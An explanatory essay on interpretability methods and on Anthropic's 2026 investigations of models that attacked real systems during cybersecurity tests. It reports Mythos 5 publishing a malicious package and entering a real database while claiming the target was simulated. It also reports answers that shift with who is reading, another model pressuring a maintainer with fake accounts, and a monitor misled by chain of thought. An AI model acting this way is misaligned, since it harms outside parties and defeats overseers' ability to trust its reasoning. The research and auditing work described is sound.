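The loan model shows why the second kind of fact can be missing from an activation. For the applicant with both income and savings, the hidden unit has the value 1 whether the bank approves margins above 0 or only those above 2. Removing the savings leaves the loan approved under the first rule but leads to rejection under the second. Because the rule applies at a later stage, the activation and any accurate description of it are the same in both cases. In a language model, the layers after the activation can make the same kind of difference. A model might also explicitly represent its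 reliance on a hint, and the activation would then contain the answer, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Better training, and too much of it

Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA in three main ways. They gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, added a weighted summary of activations from earlier in the text, and ended training with a short phase in which a judge rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which made false claims easier to avoid.

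The new version beat the old one on most tests, but not at detecting the influence of hints or guessing a blogger's age. This may be because the activations hold little more information about these things than the NLA already reports.

Longer training did not always help either. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, the NLA kept improving at finding secret words and at naming concepts injected into the activations. But it got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that contribute more to reconstruction replace those that help an auditor but contribute little. The text that mentions only income would be replaced in the same way.

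### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactual facts on a much larger scale. An AI agent searched mostly real conversations for surprising behaviour, proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script and misstated the range of numbers returned by the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

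The researchers used such experiments to collect 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change how often Gemma behaved in a certain way. The edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points for the true claims and by at most 15 for the false ones. Another language model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The tools could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself.

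The scores below give the chance that a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools clearly hurt Gemini's predictions. The result held for a second target model and when the researchers allowed more tool calls.

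The predictors made some use of what they read. Gemma once recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The NLA texts contained nothing about the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change the recommendation.

In another case, a user hadn't named a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA texts mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference. The texts were right about the topic but left out where the name had come from.

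Such omissions were typical. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found an NLA text stating that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

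So an auditor can know what a state contains and still not know why the model made its decision. The activations may hold the reason in a form that current tools miss, or the reason may lie in the weights and circuits that act on the activations. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

Most of the behaviours in the study were simple, such as coding mistakes. The researchers add that Anthropic uses these tools on more sophisticated conduct, often to find out what a model believed rather than what it would otherwise have done. But they note that a statement such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if it implies that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had not viewed the bypass that way. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

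Stated reasons did better on a related test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) covers 18 language models and 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. The models' explanations of their own answers consistently helped another model predict how they would answer the altered questions, though some explanations were misleading. The two studies used different questions and models, so they don't show that stated reasons are generally better than activations.

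### Probes for deception

A probe avoids the problem of misleading prose because it produces only a number. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results. A high total counts as a warning. Developers can use one to watch for deception if they have labelled examples of deceptive and honest behaviour to train it on.

Denamganaï's hint experiments allow a direct comparison between a probe and an NLA, although they concern hidden influence, not lying. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. In some cases a hint changed the answer, and in others the same hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe on the activations could distinguish the two kinds of case. The NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them could barely distinguish the cases once the test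 excluded a shortcut based on knowing the right answers.

For these models and hints, the activations contained information about a cause that the NLA failed to report. That counts against the idea that activations never carry counterfactual facts, although Bazzani and Mossing studied a different model and a different kind of hint. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples of one kind of cause, while the predictors in the study of prompt edits had to handle thousands of different causes.

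An NLA needs no such labels. Torrielli and colleagues applied NLAs to honest and lying transcripts from two models. Within the replies, descriptions that a judge counted as being about the deception were eight to nine times as common when the model was lying as when it was honest. An auditor could use these descriptions to decide what a probe should detect. The probe could then check many more activations than the NLA, which has to generate about 130 tokens for each one. Even with an accurate deception probe, the auditor would learn only that the model was lying, not which goal or instruction had led it to lie.

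## The Claude intrusions of 2026: stated belief and internal evidence

In 2026 Anthropic investigated several real break-ins by its models. It could read the models' actions, written reasoning and internal activity, and it could rerun the models from any point. In July it published an explanation based on the written reasoning, which it withdrew in September.

The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems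 installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was a simulation. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) used these statements to explain the incidents, concluding that the model attacked real systems by mistake because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

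Anthropic's own account showed that the written reasoning already gave grounds for doubt. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

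By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had listed motivated reasoning among the causes. On September 9, Anthropic fully reversed its position in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It said that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

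The July explanation combines two claims: that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, and that it would have stopped if it had not believed this. The second is a claim about the decision, much like a contrastive reason. Researchers can test it by changing what the model sees, without first settling what it means for a language model to believe something. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed on that question.

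### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system.

During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%. (Anthropic calls these percentages of all actions, but the run had about 1,880 actions, of which three would be less than 0.2%. The percentages must refer to a smaller set.)

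The gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, whereas nobody asked the model anything during the run. The copies also had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. This gave the model a legitimate reason to take realistic outputs for simulated ones. Anthropic had pointed out in July that such tests commonly include realistic details.

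Follow-up questions provide better evidence of bias. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, around action 70, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the rate was about 15%. It was close to zero when the package went online around action 1400, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

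Some of the changes coincided with compactions, in which software condenses the transcript to make room for more. After a compaction near action 1690, the rate rose from almost zero to about 40%. A compaction gives the model no new evidence about its surroundings, so a belief based on evidence should not have changed so much.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not see. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

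Anthropic concludes that at least some of these contradictory answers can't be honest reports of what the model believed, though it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. A model with no settled belief would also give contradictory answers. In either case, a single statement from the transcript is poor evidence of what the model believed throughout.

### Changing what the model sees

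To find out whether the stated belief made a difference to the actions, Anthropic resampled edited transcripts:

1. Choose a point in the original run.
2. Edit the last tool output, or insert a new one, so that the surroundings look more clearly real or more clearly simulated.
3. Let the model continue from there for several turns, while another Claude model invents the tool outputs.
4. Have a grading model record what the first model says and does.
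5. Repeat this many times, and compare the results with continuations of the unedited transcript.

Anthropic applied this method at action 58, when Mythos 5 was only exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The results at action 67 were:

| Evidence shown to Mythos 5 | Wrote that the target might be real | Acted outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original run | about 11% | about 45% |
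| Signs that the target is real | 88% | about 45% |
| Signs that the target is simulated | almost never | about 45% |

The 88% and 45% in the second row add up to 133%, so if both columns describe the same continuations, at least 33% of those continuations included both the remark and the action. In one continuation the model wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". At action 58 the evidence made no clear difference to the actions either.

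This result is strong evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it took everything for a simulation, making it doubt this should have made attacks less common. However, the doubt may have been slight. A model can write that a target might be real and still deny soon afterwards that it could be doing any harm. When Anthropic added a question at the end of the continuations from both points, only 17% of the answers after signs of a real target acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems. The rate was 10% with the original evidence and 3% with signs of a simulation.

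Stronger evidence changed the model's behavior. Anthropic added one line to the tool output saying that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulation or replica. The rate of uploading the package by the original route fell to 0%, although in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The July explanation was therefore right that Mythos 5 would not knowingly continue by that route against a target it had been told was real. But it wrongly treated the model's ignorance as innocent, when the model had continued despite evidence that its target was probably real.

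The unambiguous line may also have worked partly because it was recent. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% after one turn of its own activity, and 40% after three. It never stopped without the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

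### Signs of doubt inside the model

Anthropic also used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, to look for internal activity that contradicted what Mythos 5 wrote. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a collection of texts.

Anthropic used the T-lens to look for signals for words that express uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", in sentences that said without hedging that the environment was simulated. These signals were raised at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched controls.

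The NLA results supported the same conclusion. The model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions, but for 44 of these (19%), the NLA texts indicated that it was real. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA text described a real one.

Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and says it only weakly suggests a mismatch between the model's words and its internal state. That seems right, because the difference in hedging signals is only 3.4 percentage points and Anthropic gives no control rate for the NLA figure. The word "real" in an NLA text is also ambiguous, since a checkout page may be "real" in that it loads and has working buttons, even if the model assumes someone built it for the exercise.

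Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. For 103 of them (4%), repeated NLA readings consistently described rationalisation, for example "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic says this may have an innocent explanation too. The model was arguing that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have carried on afterwards, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

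Anthropic reports no experiment that altered these states in Mythos 5 to see whether the attack would change. By the standard Šekrst and Geld propose, the readings are therefore at most evidence of what the states contained.

### A model whose stated belief affected its actions

Another incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. When its assigned target shut down, the model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had cited this as grounds for cautious optimism.

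For the September assessment, Anthropic restarted the model many times from the point where it had stopped. In some runs Anthropic edited the company's details, and in others it prefilled the model's reasoning by writing the first sentence and letting the model continue.

| Change made by Anthropic | Runs in which the model stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
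| Prefilled with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Prefilled with "this is simulated" | 0% |
| Prefilled with "this is real" | 100% |

The quoted words in the table summarise the prefilled statements. The first row shows that a single transcript can mislead, because the stop that reassured Anthropic in July was unlikely at that point. The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But Anthropic points out that the model's choices may be correlated, in which case a model that carries on once could carry on indefinitely.

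The last row shows that a stated belief can control an action. When the research model's reasoning began by asserting that the situation was real, the attack always ended. Mythos 5 often wrote that its target might be real, yet it attacked at the same rate as before. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 edited tool outputs, which the model could explain away, but put a flat assertion into the research model's own reasoning. Even a neutral statement inserted there raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%.

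The two models behaved more alike when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic replayed the research model's long investigation and showed it only clear signs that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real targets, but it always continued the task by starting to look for simulated ones. Mythos 5 did the same in some of its continuations after the line about a live host.

When Anthropic gave the research model instructions that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. This suggests that having no way to quit contributed to the attack. Nobody could have learned this from the model's statements about simulations.

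In a third incident, the relevant belief was about permission. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model described the company's website and users as real but assumed they were part of the exercise. Adding a domain record that showed the business was several years old made almost no difference: the model acted against the company in 67% of continuations, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to 0%. An investigator who tested only whether Opus 4.7 thought the target was real would have missed its belief about permission.

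### Which evidence changed the explanation

Although the July explanation had relied on the models' own words, Anthropic says it still trusts chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and internal readings, which are sensitive to how researchers set them up. Among results from grading models, however, it is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as those from resampling, because a badly calibrated grader distorts these less.

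Experience is a weak reason to trust the chain of thought here, because reading it led to the mistaken explanation. But the same text contained much of the evidence against that explanation, including the remark that a real attack would not be okay and the odd argument from the date. Anthropic also found five places where Mythos 5 responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was, though none of these steps was harmful. The chain of thought was more informative about how the model handled evidence than about what it believed.

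The actions alone could not have shown whether the model was confused or reckless, because either kind of model might have published the same package. Resampling helped to distinguish the two by showing how the probability of an action changed with the evidence. The internal readings were consistent with Anthropic's new explanation but would not have established it.

No one has explained the mechanism. Anthropic used its tools to describe some of the intermediate states, but did not trace how Mythos 5 processed the evidence that the internet was real or explain why that evidence had so little effect on its actions. Anthropic instead looked for an origin in training and found no single cause. One possible cause is that models learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many training environments are simulations. A version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained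 on a wider range of exercises in respecting limits had an average score for biased reasoning of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

### A monitor persuaded by the reasoning

The choice of evidence affects oversight. Anthropic ran the transcripts through a new monitor designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness after the event. The monitor, a Claude model with a second filter behind it, reads the chain of thought along with the actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

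Removing the chain of thought is not a general solution. The same monitor would have caught the research model, but probably only because that model eventually recognised the harm and wrote about it. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic suggests that the harm was hard to see in the actions. One remedy would be to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any large disagreement, since the reasoning helped the monitor in one incident and misled it in the other.

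Anthropic also has monitors that block suspicious actions as they happen, and it reports that these reliably catch behaviour of this kind.

### Repeating the attacks in simulation

Newer models show how hard it is to test the simulation excuse safely. Anthropic built an artificial version of the capture-the-flag test and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed the people in it were bots or actors.

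We would expect this pattern whether the belief makes the model willing to do harm or the model adopts the belief to excuse harm it is already inclined to do. The test can't easily separate these possibilities, because the model is correct when it calls this environment a simulation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same question after a separate incident in its own tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). In early August, while Anthropic was still attributing its own incidents to a false belief, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic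 models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

The institute's later investigation gives further reason not to take the stated belief at face value. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation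 is simulated.

Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation. It is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of the transcripts.

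Anthropic's evaluations of later models try to distinguish internal states that affect behaviour from those that are merely present. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

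cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The scores can't answer that question, because they come from reading internal states, not from changing them. Resampling with the awareness raised or lowered would test the connection directly, as the edited transcripts did for Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.
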